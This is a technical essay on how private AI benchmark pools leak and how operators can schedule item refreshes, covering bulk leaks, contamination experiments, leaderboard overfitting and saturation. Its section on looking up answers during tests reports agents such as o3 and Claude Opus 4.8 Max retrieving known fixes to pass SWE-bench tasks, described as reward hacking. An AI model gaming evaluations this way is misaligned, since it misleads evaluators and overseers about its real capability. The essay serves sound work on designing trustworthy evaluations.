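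Testing many models together makes their scores comparable within a round, but not between rounds. The operator could repeat a few items in every round to link the results, but those items would have the most chances to leak. Sealing the pool is more useful for comparing rounds because it lets the operator keep a fixed set for years. Testing by date makes comparison difficult, as retiring items after use does, when two models' cutoffs are far apart, because few items may be new to both.

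Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions. Cruz and Aji argue that closed tests make it harder for other researchers to work out why a score changed or to learn anything from it. This may be one reason open tests remain common. CodeSOTA's *Every lab quotes the same benchmarks. How many can you train on?* counts 33 fully open tests among 47 that leading developers cite, and only eight that are private or withhold their answers. CodeSOTA sells private tests, so it has an interest in publicizing these figures.

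Outsiders also have to trust whoever runs a closed test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points to a possible conflict of interest when the same company sells training data to developers and ranks their models. Questions in the data it sells could resemble the ones in its test, even if nobody leaks an item. The paper reports no sign of this effect in Scale's rankings at the time.

Retirement on use has an advantage here, because the operator can publish items as soon as it has finished with them. Cruz and Aji suggest publishing a digital fingerprint of the encrypted tasks beforehand, so that anyone can later confirm that the organisers did not change them after seeing the entries. An operator that wants to keep its items can instead publish others of the same kind. AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is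 the AILuminate benchmark?*

Enclaves can help outsiders check a score without seeing the questions. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses signed fingerprints to let them verify which software ran the benchmark. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate proposal with a similar name, would also tie the score to a fingerprint of the model's weights. Customers could then confirm that they are using the model that earned the score, but they would still have to trust that the questions are good.

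## Whether items leak one at a time or all at once

Schedules and limits on use both rely on the coupon model, in which every item enters the pool secret and then leaks through many small, independent draws. In many documented cases of contamination, however, items either were public before they became test questions or leaked together in one file. Most of these cases concern public benchmarks, so they are better evidence of how items spread than of how often a private pool leaks. As before, figures without a cited source are calculated.

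### Items that were public before they entered the pool

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. For each task, the model has to write a fix that passes the project's own tests. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for reasons it gives in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

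OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, accepted fix and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details of the task from the other model. A judge model rated how much new detail each answer contained. Another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

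All three models had memorized at least some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one after seeing a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed in another and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, wrote out details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. OpenAI published examples but no count of the tasks each model had memorized, so the audit proves contamination but doesn't show what share of the tasks it affects.

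Some of this knowledge may have come from public documentation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not ask for. The model's reasoning placed the parameter's introduction around version 4.1 of the web framework Django. The model could have learned that from Django's public release notes without seeing SWE-bench.

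The coupon model can include such items. Let b be the share of new items that the collector already holds when they enter the pool, and let C be the coverage that the schedule would produce if every item started out secret. If later leaks are equally likely for all items, then

coverage = b + (1 − b) × C.

No rate of replacement can bring coverage below b. The worked schedule has five draws a week, oldest-first replacement and a target of 10% mean coverage. To meet that target, the operator needs 23 new items a week if b is zero, 46 if b is 5%, and about 226 if b is 9%. If b is 10% or more, the target cannot be met. The delay between a model's training cutoff and its test doesn't help either, because the underlying material may have become public years before the item existed.

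An audit of SWE-bench Pro shows how uncertain b can be. The public part of this newer test has 731 tasks, many from projects whose licences may discourage commercial developers from training on them. *AgentSeal* reports that the accepted fixes for 234 tasks (32%) also appear in public repositories other than the original. Only 12 tasks (1.6%) matched the audit's own index of the kind of text used for training. A schedule with a 10% cap could work if b were 1.6%, but not if it were 32%. However, the audit had no dates for the copied fixes, and people may have made some of the copies while running the benchmark.

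OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February, after it found less contamination there and found no model that could reproduce a complete fix. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after finding that about 30% of the public tasks were broken (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). By then, OpenAI was already noting evidence of memorization alongside scores on the test.

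An operator can keep b low by having experts write items from scratch, which OpenAI now favours despite the cost. Even then, b may be above zero because a new question can share its logic with an old one.

### Whole files at once

In July 2026 a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open language model, with a detailed account of its training data. People who inspected the data found reworded questions from GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), one training dataset was meant to contain only reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks, and the software that assembled it chose files by their labels. GPQA has no separate practice questions, and its entire test is labeled "train" on the hosting site Hugging Face, so the software included the whole test.

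*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same kind of mistake also let in the TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling benchmarks. One faulty rule let in hundreds of questions from four tests, whereas in the coupon model each question would have leaked through a separate accident.

No one noticed the leak during training. The model's GPQA Diamond score climbed gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, much as its scores on other tests did, so a sudden leak need not cause a sudden jump in scores. The team has since removed the affected items and GPQA results, and it now searches its training data for runs of words that also appear in its tests. That search should catch exact copies but may miss reworded ones like those that caused this leak. The filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tested mostly missed reworded copies.

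A private test can also leak in bulk. CursorBench is an internal test of coding agents at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Epoch AI describes the test's tasks as taken from real sessions in that editor. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI. In a footnote to its July 2026 announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data and given the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor left out the CursorBench result, removed the data for future models and began a larger update of the test. It called the exact impact unclear, so we can't tell how many tasks leaked.

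The material leaked from the company's own files into its training data, not through a session, so neither retiring items after use nor sealing the test would have stopped it.

Models' outputs also suggest that benchmarks leak as whole files. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved a problem from HumanEval, a public programming test, and was allowed to keep writing. It produced the next four problems in their original order, with their reference solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. Over many such runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, 85% of OpenBookQA, 80% of GSM8K and 35% of GPQA's main set. The figure was below 15% for each of the other 16 benchmarks.

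One of those 16 was HumanEval+, which uses the same problems as HumanEval with revised solutions. The model reproduced only 6% of it in full. The most likely explanation is that the training data contained the original file but not the revised one, or contained the revised one much less often. If the model had learned the questions from pages scattered across the web, it would be unlikely to reproduce them in order, or to reproduce one edition so much more than the other.

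Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, gives a rough view of leaks over time. *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* lists the share of each benchmark's entries found in successive releases of the archive. For six releases from 2025, the results were:

| Benchmark | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.0% | 0.8% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 7.3% |
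| MGSM | 5.6% | 1.6% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 72.8% | 6.0% |
| SQuAD | 2.7% | 33.0% | 10.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| MMLU | 13.5% | 9.0% | 12.1% | 11.5% | 11.7% | 9.2% |

GSM8K averages about 16%. If its questions had turned up independently at that rate, chance would usually move the figure by only a point or two between releases. A jump from 0.7% to 74.2% almost certainly means the crawler found a page or file containing most of the test. MGSM is a multilingual version of GSM8K and peaked in the same release, so one source may account for both.

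MMLU items seem to leak more steadily, though the crawler may have revisited the same pages each time. A developer that trains on every release accumulates the items from all of them, so its GSM8K coverage jumps to at least 74% and never falls.

### Adding bulk leaks to the formulas

A bulk leak is one event that reveals all or most of the live pool. Suppose such leaks reveal everything and occur at random at an average rate μ, in addition to the λ ordinary draws per week. The rate at which any one secret item leaks, known as its hazard, is then

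λ/n + μ.

Enlarging the pool reduces λ/n because the same draws are spread over more items. It does not change μ, because a bulk leak exposes every item, regardless of the pool's size.

With oldest-first replacement, the earlier formula for mean coverage still holds if x is (λ/n + μ)L. Nobody has measured μ, the rate of bulk leaks, so the value used here is an assumed 0.2 a year, or one bulk leak every five years on average. At that rate, to keep mean coverage at 10% in the example pool of 1,000 items, the operator has to cut each item's lifetime from 43 weeks to 24 and write 41 new items a week instead of 23.

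A pool of 10,000 items could keep them for more than eight years if they leaked only through ordinary draws. With bulk leaks, it can keep them for at most 49 weeks, so the operator has to write about 200 new items a week. Under these leaks, no pool can keep its items longer than 56 weeks.

The chance that coverage is above the cap at any given moment is a more useful measure here than mean coverage, because coverage is 100% just after a bulk leak and low most of the rest of the time.

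Right after a bulk leak, the collector holds every live item. With oldest-first replacement, the share of the pool that dates from before the leak falls steadily and is 1 − s/L after a time s. Ignoring ordinary draws, coverage therefore stays above the cap θ until s reaches (1 − θ)L. It follows that coverage is above the cap exactly when a bulk leak has occurred within the last (1 − θ)L. If bulk leaks are independent of one another, the chance of this is

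1 − e^(−μ(1 − θ)L).

Keeping that chance at or below δ requires

L ≤ −ln(1 − δ)/(μ(1 − θ)).

For μ = 0.2 a year, δ = 5% and θ = 10%, the limit is 0.0513/0.18 = 0.285 years, or about 3.4 months. The table shows how the limit changes with the assumed rate, with δ and θ unchanged.

| Assumed frequency of bulk leaks | Longest lifetime | New items a week, pool of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 6.8 months | 34 |
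| Once in 5 years | 3.4 months | 67 |
| Once in 2 years | 1.4 months | 168 |
| Once a year | 0.7 months | 336 |

Adding the five ordinary draws a week makes little difference. With one bulk leak in five years, they shorten the lifetime to 3.3 months and raise the number of new items to about 70 a week.

The choice of cap also matters much less when items leak in bulk. Raising θ from 10% to 50% extends the lifetime from 3.4 to 6.2 months. Without bulk leaks, the same change would let each item stay live about seven times as long.

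With bulk leaks, a 5% chance of being over the cap usually means several good years and then about three months in which most scores are suspect, rather than two or three bad weeks every year. The chance of at least one bulk leak over ten years is 86%, so no schedule can give an operator a 90% chance of staying under the cap for a decade. When items leaked independently, 34 new items a week were enough to do so.

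Bulk leaks also strengthen the case for swapping the whole pool at once. Oldest-first replacement removes leaked items gradually, whereas a swap removes them all on one day, and on average that day comes halfway through the interval between swaps. The chance of being over the cap because of a bulk leak is then

1 − (1 − e^(−μL))/(μL),

or about μL/2. The earlier schedule that swapped the worked pool every 21 weeks, to keep ordinary leaks under 10%, brings this chance to 3.9%. It takes about 47 new items a week, compared with 70 for oldest-first replacement. The better method therefore depends on how items leak.

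Operators that use each item only once are also exposed to bulk leaks, which take the items still waiting to be used. If an operator serves 50 items a week from a stock of 1,000, each item waits 20 weeks. If it holds only 100 and writes new ones as it goes, each waits two weeks, and the chance of exceeding a 10% cap falls below 1%.

### Looking up answers during the test

Replacing every item within the training delay keeps models from being tested on leaked items they were trained on, even after a bulk leak. However, an agent with web access can still find an answer posted the morning of the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that agents can find answers online even when the test is newer than the model.

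Successful lookups seemed rare when CAISI published its findings in late 2025. CAISI searched its records of agents attempting 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that OpenAI's o3 had solved two of them by consulting a later version of the code. It found no such cases for the four other models it checked, although its search may have missed some cases.

More recent models do this far more often. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro and found that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs. Most of those fixes came from the public web and the rest from project histories supplied with the tasks. When Jain closed both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

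These figures also show that a model can retrieve an answer it doesn't need. Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix in roughly 55% of all runs, but its score fell only 14 points without access. If removing access did no other harm, the model could have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without the fix. The rates also depend on the instructions, since telling a model to keep working made it try to retrieve the fix more often.

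OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of that rise may have come from models getting better at looking up existing fixes.

Leakage also depends on the agent's search tools. Wang and colleagues checked the pages that three commercial research agents visited while answering 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of them, Step Deep Research for nine, and Valyu Deep Research for none. Valyu appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. On PubMedQA, a test built from PubMed articles, it opened pages containing both question and answer for 78% of items. Web search raised Gemini's MedQA score only from 97% to 99%.

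To include lookup in the model, let C be the share of live items whose answers are posted publicly, and f the chance that an agent finds a posted answer. The agent can then look up a fraction fC of the answers on its next test, on average. This fraction does not depend on the training delay, so if a thief posts the whole pool and f is 60%, an agent with any training cutoff finds 60% of the answers on average.

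The simplest protection is to cut off web access during the test. Jain's stricter setup blocks the network except for approved sources of software packages, and Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same isolated collection of documents. Neither setup can measure how well an agent searches the open web, so an operator that wants to measure that has to base its refresh schedule on everything posted up to the day of the test.

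Jain prefers tests built from private code, such as CursorBench, because agents can use their normal tools without finding the answers online. Such a test can still end up in a model's training data, as happened with Grok 4.5.

### Splitting the pool across separate stores

People who favour rotation can reply that a bulk leak exposes the whole pool only if all the items are stored together. An operator could divide them among several stores, each with its own files, passwords and staff, so that one theft or mistake reveals only part of the pool.

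How much splitting the pool helps depends on whether it creates more opportunities for leaks. The table gives the longest lifetime that keeps the chance of exceeding a 10% cap at 5%, assuming that each store replaces its oldest items first and that there are no ordinary draws. The middle column assumes one bulk leak every five years across all stores, with each leak hitting a single store, while the right-hand column assumes one every five years in each store.

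| Number of stores | One leak in five years in total | One leak in five years per store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 months | 3.4 months |
| 2 | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 5 | 6.1 months | 1.2 months |
| 10 | More than 2 years | About 3 months |

With ten equal stores, a single leak reveals 10% of the pool and cannot push coverage over a 10% cap, so only leaks that come close together can break it. For a cap of θ, the operator needs at least 1/θ stores to get this protection. With five stores, each leak reveals 20% and still breaks the 10% cap. If every store leaks as often as the original one did, splitting the pool five ways therefore breaks the cap more often, because there are five times as many leaks.

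There is some evidence for the reply. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced most of HumanEval and GSM8K but nothing from several other benchmarks, so one test file can leak without the others leaking. Ellamind, a partner company in the Soofi consortium, had also withheld its own test data from training. The Decoder reports that this private test confirmed the model's results after the GPQA leak came to light.

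However, the same leak also shows that separately published datasets can leak together. Different people created the four benchmarks and published them as different datasets, but all four still leaked through the same mistake because their labels looked like those of training data. Similarly, ten folders of test items that one employee can copy count as one store, because they can all leak at once. A sensible design would separate the people, access rights and file formats as well as the files.

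### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful missing evidence is the date each item first appeared outside the operator's control. With these dates for many pools, researchers could count new leaks per week or month. If items leaked independently at a steady rate, the variance of those counts would roughly equal their average. Bulk leaks would make the variance far larger. Researchers could also use dates that precede an item's entry into the pool to find the value of b, which *AgentSeal* could not establish for SWE-bench Pro.

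Researchers would also need to know when crawlers visited each page and which crawls each developer used. A crawler might collect in one day items that people had posted over several months, so a slow leak could look sudden in the archive. A model trained on that archive would get the items all at once, while a scraper that read the page as it grew would get them gradually.

Estimating μ is harder, because the known cases come from people who noticed a leak and disclosed it, and nobody counts the pools that stayed secret. Operators would also have to report the years without a bulk leak. If they watched similar pools for a combined 15 years and saw no bulk leak, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.2 a year. Showing that it was below 0.02 a year with the same confidence would take 150 pool-years without a bulk leak. Both figures assume that the operators would have noticed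 any leak.

Developers hold much of the other evidence. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed developers' practices for 30 models and found that most models had no public figures on how much of their test material was also in their training data. Outsiders cannot measure the overlap without access to the training data. The Soofi team had made its data available, and outsiders found the GPQA questions in it within about ten days of the model's release.

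## Whether coverage is the right quantity to control

Coverage matters to an operator only as a guide to how far leaks distort scores, and it can be a poor one. A leaked item may not raise a score at all, and leaked items may make unleaked ones easier. A developer can also fit a model to the pool by studying published scores, without having any of the items. Even a test that never leaks can stop distinguishing between the best models. An operator that pays for hundreds of new items a year to keep coverage under 10% may therefore be controlling the wrong quantity. As before, figures without a cited source are calculated.

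### From coverage to score

Suppose that holding an item raises a model's chance of answering it correctly by Δ. If C is served coverage, the expected score rises by

bias = C × Δ.

In the earlier scoring example, a leak raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 100%, so Δ is 0.4 and 10% coverage adds 4 points.

On a test of 500 items, a score near 50% has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points from chance alone. A bias of 4 points is nearly twice that, and it stays the same when the operator adds items or averages several sessions, while chance error shrinks. In one session of 50 items, chance error is about 7 points and would hide the bias. In an average of 20 such sessions, chance error is about 1.6 points, which is smaller than the bias.

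An operator can use the formula to choose a coverage cap. If it will accept a bias of b, the cap is

θ = b/Δ.

For a bias of one point, the cap is 2.5% if Δ is 0.4 and 10% if Δ is 0.1. In the worked schedule, the first cap requires about 98 new items a week and the second requires 23. A wrong guess about Δ can therefore throw off the refresh rate as much as a wrong guess about the capture probability.

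Δ also depends on how good the model already is. A model that answers a share a of unseen items correctly can gain at most 1 − a on a leaked one. If it gets every leaked item right, its expected score is

a + C × (1 − a).

With 10% coverage, a model with a true score of 10% scores 19%, while one with a true score of 90% scores 91%. Equal exposure therefore raises weak models' scores the most and narrows the gaps between models.

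### How much a leaked item adds

Researchers measure Δ by deliberately putting test questions into a model's training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, did this with MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems that require written solutions. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the test. With ten copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as those that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the ceiling.

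Coverage was 100% in every contaminated run, so it could not have predicted which models would score well. If a model needs 100 copies of an item, independent draws would almost never supply them, although reposts of a single leak could.

Other tests need far fewer copies. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters and held back 10,000 others. The table shows how many percentage points higher each model scored on the leaked questions than on the held-back ones.

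| Parameters | Score on unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | +6 | +15 | +38 | +54 |
| 350 million | 45% | +11 | +25 | +44 | +51 |
| 774 million | 49% | +16 | +32 | +44 | +47 |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | +16 | +30 | +40 | +43 |

Four copies raised the largest model's score by 16 points, while ten copies of MATH barely helped the models in the other study. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice test only requires a model to rate the right option above a few others. A memorized MATH solution can run to hundreds of words, and one wrong word can throw off the rest. An operator may lower Δ by asking questions that need long answers.

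Scores also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next word. Schaeffer and colleagues found that raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about two for lightly contaminated ones. But even their largest model is tiny by current standards and could solve almost no MATH problems without help. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so the threshold of 100 may not hold for them.

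The effect of a leak can also fade. Partway through training OLMo-7B, Bordt and colleagues added four copies of four benchmarks to its training data, and its scores rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, that gain had shrunk by 87%, to about two points. In a small model, even 144 copies eventually made no difference to accuracy. This required new training data; when they repeated the same text instead, part of the effect remained.

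A leak late in training has less time to fade. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports on fine-tuning, the shorter stage of training that follows the main run. Adding three copies of six whole benchmarks to the fine-tuning data raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score from 42.5% to 53.3%. This 10.8-point gain at 100% coverage means Δ was about 0.11. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples produced a higher average, 61.2%. Soofi S also remained far from a perfect score after the GPQA Diamond leak.

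Rewording has produced mixed results. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed their numbers, the gain disappeared. *Hubble* (2025), which introduces a set of models for studying memorization, reports gains on three tests from a single copy of each question. But when the researchers inserted questions from another test, WinoGrande, in multiple-choice form and tested the models in fill-in-the-blank form, more copies made the models worse. In *CleanScore* (2026), scores on the original questions were 18.7 points higher than on the reworded ones after the original test leaked, but 9.1 points lower when the reworded test leaked instead. Rewording items between sessions may thus weaken a leak of the old wording, but it doesn't help if the new wording leaks.

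These experiments put Δ between about zero and 0.54, so 10% coverage could add nothing to a score or more than five points. For models that can only recall their training data, the assumed 0.4 is close to the worst case. It is more realistic for agents that search the web, because they don't need to memorize anything, so an operator could reasonably set a lower cap for them.

A developer could also leave coverage alone and correct the score for contamination. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes planting some test items in the training data a known number of times, measuring how much they raise scores, and subtracting the estimated gain. The researchers simulated this with the Hubble models, which come in pairs trained with and without inserted test questions. They built 500-question tests with 30% of the questions contaminated and compared each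 corrected score with the clean twin's score. The method suits a developer that controls its own training data, but an outside operator cannot plant items in that data or know how many times the model saw them.

### Items that teach each other

The bias formula assumes that a leaked item affects only its own answer. Let u be the gain on items that the collector does not hold. The formula then becomes

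bias = C × Δ + (1 − C) × u.

If u is as large as Δ, the bias is Δ regardless of coverage. Spiesberger and colleagues measured both gains, u and Δ, in their experiment with Olmo 3 on MuSR and in similar experiments on two other benchmarks.

| Training material | Gain on leaked half | Gain on other half |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 22 points | 21 points |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 20 to 22 | 20 to 22 |
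| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 2.3 | −0.7 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 16.6 | 2.4 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 8.7 | 7.2 |

On MuSR, the simple formula predicts a bias of about 10 points across the whole test, but the actual bias was about 20. In this respect MuSR behaves like a pool with a single item, because once any substantial part of it leaks, capping leaks from the rest no longer helps.

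The training examples included worked solutions by a stronger model, so Olmo 3 might simply have learned to reason better. Its score on TrueDetective, another test of reasoning about mysteries, did not rise, but this is weak evidence against that explanation because the score was close to chance before and after training. A second experiment provides better evidence. The researchers replaced 5% of an ordinary fine-tuning set with semantic duplicates, and three models trained on it scored 10 to 11 points higher than the same models trained on clean data on the MuSR questions whose duplicates they had not seen. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the clean model's score fell during training.

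Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55% to 67%, so some of what the model learned was evidently useful beyond the benchmark. By contrast, *Hubble* reports little improvement on unseen questions after test questions entered the main training run, which comes before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on worked solutions may improve performance on other items more than including a few test questions among billions of words of training text does.

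The problem is easiest to calculate when a program generates the items. A template is a question with blanks for names or numbers, and each way of filling them gives a new item. Suppose a pool comes from k templates, and a model that has learned one item from a template can answer all the others. The coupons are then the templates. A collector needs

k × H_k, or roughly k ln k,

draws on average to cover them all, however many items they produce. With 100 templates, this takes about 519 draws by the exact formula and 461 by the approximation. Half the templates take only 69 draws. A program that turns those templates into 100,000 questions does not slow the leak at all.

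A refresh schedule that limits item coverage can fail when items share templates. Suppose the 1,000 items in the worked example come from 100 templates, and the operator replaces 23 items a week with new ones from the same templates. After 43 weeks, item coverage is 10%, as planned, but the collector has seen 88% of the templates. The bias could be 35 points instead of four. To keep template coverage at 10%, the operator would have to write 23 new templates a week and retire each one after about a month.

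The extra items add little to the precision of the test either. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) analyses a mathematics benchmark with 100 templates and 20 items from each. Going from 10 items per template to 20 reduced the standard error by only 3%, and adding more items per template could reduce it by at most another 3.4%. Adding templates would help more, because most of the remaining error comes from differences between them.

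A model does not always learn a template from one item. The models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained could not solve MATH problems with changed numbers even after training on thousands of copies of the originals, though a more capable model might. An operator that doesn't know how much learning one item helps a model with others from the same template can plan for the worst case by counting templates instead of items. The coupon-collector formulas still apply, with templates as the unit of coverage. Counting is harder for hand-written pools, because someone has to decide which questions are similar enough to count as one.

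### Scores that reveal the answers

A published score reveals a little about the test answers. The ARC Prize Foundation's first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, used the same 100 private tasks in all four of its competitions from 2020 to 2024. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimates that participants received about 10,000 scores on those tasks. They could fit their programs to the hidden tasks without seeing any of them, by watching which changes raised the score.

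Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how far a determined participant could take this on a test of yes-or-no questions:

1. The participant submits many sets of random answers.
2. It keeps the sets that score above 50%.
3. For each question, it submits the answer that most of those sets gave.

Each set that beats 50% agrees with the true answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. On a fixed test of 1,000 questions, 1,000 random submissions would bring the final score to about 71%, but the same method would score 50% on new questions. The participant does not need to read the questions, because it could submit programs that convert the wording of each question into an arbitrary but fixed yes or no.

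Serving only a sample of the pool slows this attack. If each session serves 50 random items from a pool of 1,000, the same 1,000 submissions raise the score to only about 55%. Reaching 71% would take 20 times as many submissions, a factor equal to the effective bank size, n/g. Replacing items also helps, because what the attacker learned about a retired item is no longer useful. But coverage would stay at zero throughout the attack, so an operator who watched only coverage would have no warning.

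Honest developers can inflate their scores by accident. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model on 500 items and publishes the best score, that score will be about 4.5 points too high on average, assuming independent errors. This is slightly more than the bias from 10% coverage in the earlier example.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout designed to limit what people can learn from repeated tests. The method, Thresholdout, uses a practice set that anyone may study and a hidden set of questions of the same kind. It compares each submission's average scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, it returns only the practice score, so the participant learns little more than that the two agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with some random noise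 added and deducts one from a budget, B. It stops answering once the budget is gone. The threshold is also noisy, so that no single hidden item has much effect on what participants see.

To answer m questions with an error below τ, except with probability β, Thresholdout needs a hidden set of a size proportional to

(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min{B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The number of submissions, m, appears only inside logarithms, so it can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set. The budget B, which limits how many submissions may do much better on the practice set than on new data, must grow more slowly than the square of the hidden set's size.

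The guarantee is too weak for a typical test pool. With the constants in the proof, the hidden set needs about seven million items to limit the error to five points over 1,000 submissions, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. The method may work with far fewer items in practice, but an operator with 1,000 items could not rely on the theorem.

Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, is simpler. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of five points, a participant can see at most about 20 improvements, however often they submit. The table shows how the worst-case error depends on the number of submissions, k, and test items, n, omitting constant factors.

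| Leaderboard | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, publishes every score | At least √(k/n) |
| Ladder | At most (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) |
| Best possible method | At least √(log k/n) |

On a test of 1,000 items, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies an ordinary leaderboard's bound by ten but raises the Ladder's by only about 12%. These guarantees apply only to a leaderboard's best score so far, not to every submission. They also weaken if participants use several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a sample size for the Ladder that grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

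Real participants seem to do much less damage than the worst case allows. Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle contest with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams and found little overfitting. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. They suggest that people who only check whether a new version clearly beats their old one behave as if the Ladder were already in place. ARC tasks are also protected because the answer is a grid of colours, which random guesses almost never match.

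*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) recommends using one private set for intermediate scores and another for the final ranking, and ARC-AGI-2 does this with 120 tasks in each. The final set can stay unused until the end of a competition, when participants can no longer change their programs. An operator can easily add a separate final set to a refresh schedule, but needs to count published scores as well as exposed items.

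### Private benchmarks that stop separating models

Secrecy may not keep a test useful for long. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer reliably distinguish the best models. They collected benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, added widely cited benchmarks and others that filled gaps, and kept 60 text benchmarks after filtering. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, such as its age, size and whether its test data was public.

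For each benchmark, they took the scores of the five best models. If s₁ is the highest of these, s₅ the lowest and SE the standard error of the difference between them, the saturation index is

exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²).

The index is close to 1 when the five scores are nearly equal and close to 0 when they are far apart compared with chance error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or above, which counted as highly saturated.

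The 56 public benchmarks and the four private ones had similar index values, with no significant difference. Age and test size were the most consistent predictors. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated. Templated benchmarks did not differ significantly from the others. The researchers conclude that hiding the test set is not enough as a long-term defence, because developers can still optimize for the type of question.

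If they are right, an operator that spends its whole budget on secrecy will end up with a secret test that can no longer be used to rank the best models. But four private benchmarks are too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying saturation rate would run from 7% to 93%.

The index also depends on how it accounts for test size. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if each test had the square root of its number of items. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 1,000-item test and the fifth-best scores 85%. The index is then 0.70, on the border of high saturation. With all 1,000 items in the formula, it would be about 0.00001, because a five-point gap is easy to detect on a test that large. When they used full item counts, the order of the benchmarks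 changed little, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category out of five. The comparison between public and private tests is therefore more informative than the count of 29.

Saturation can also have a harmless cause. If the test is sound, the best models may score alike because they have all mastered the task. A total score can't show whether that has happened. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives the example of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU. Newer models scored higher on it than older models had on the original. Without results for individual items, nobody can say how much of the rise came from ability and how much from contamination.

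A coverage cap helps the operator judge how much of a high score could come from leaked items. If a model scores 90% and the collector holds at most 10% of the items, the model's expected score on unseen items is at least about 89%, even if it got every leaked item right. If the collector might hold half the items, that expected score could be as low as 80%. This calculation ignores chance error and any learning that spreads between items, so its accuracy depends on the operator's choice of unit. Where the calculation applies, the operator can conclude that the test has become too easy and start writing harder questions, instead of replacing old ones with more of the same. An operator that already has to write 23 new items a week can make them harder without writing more.

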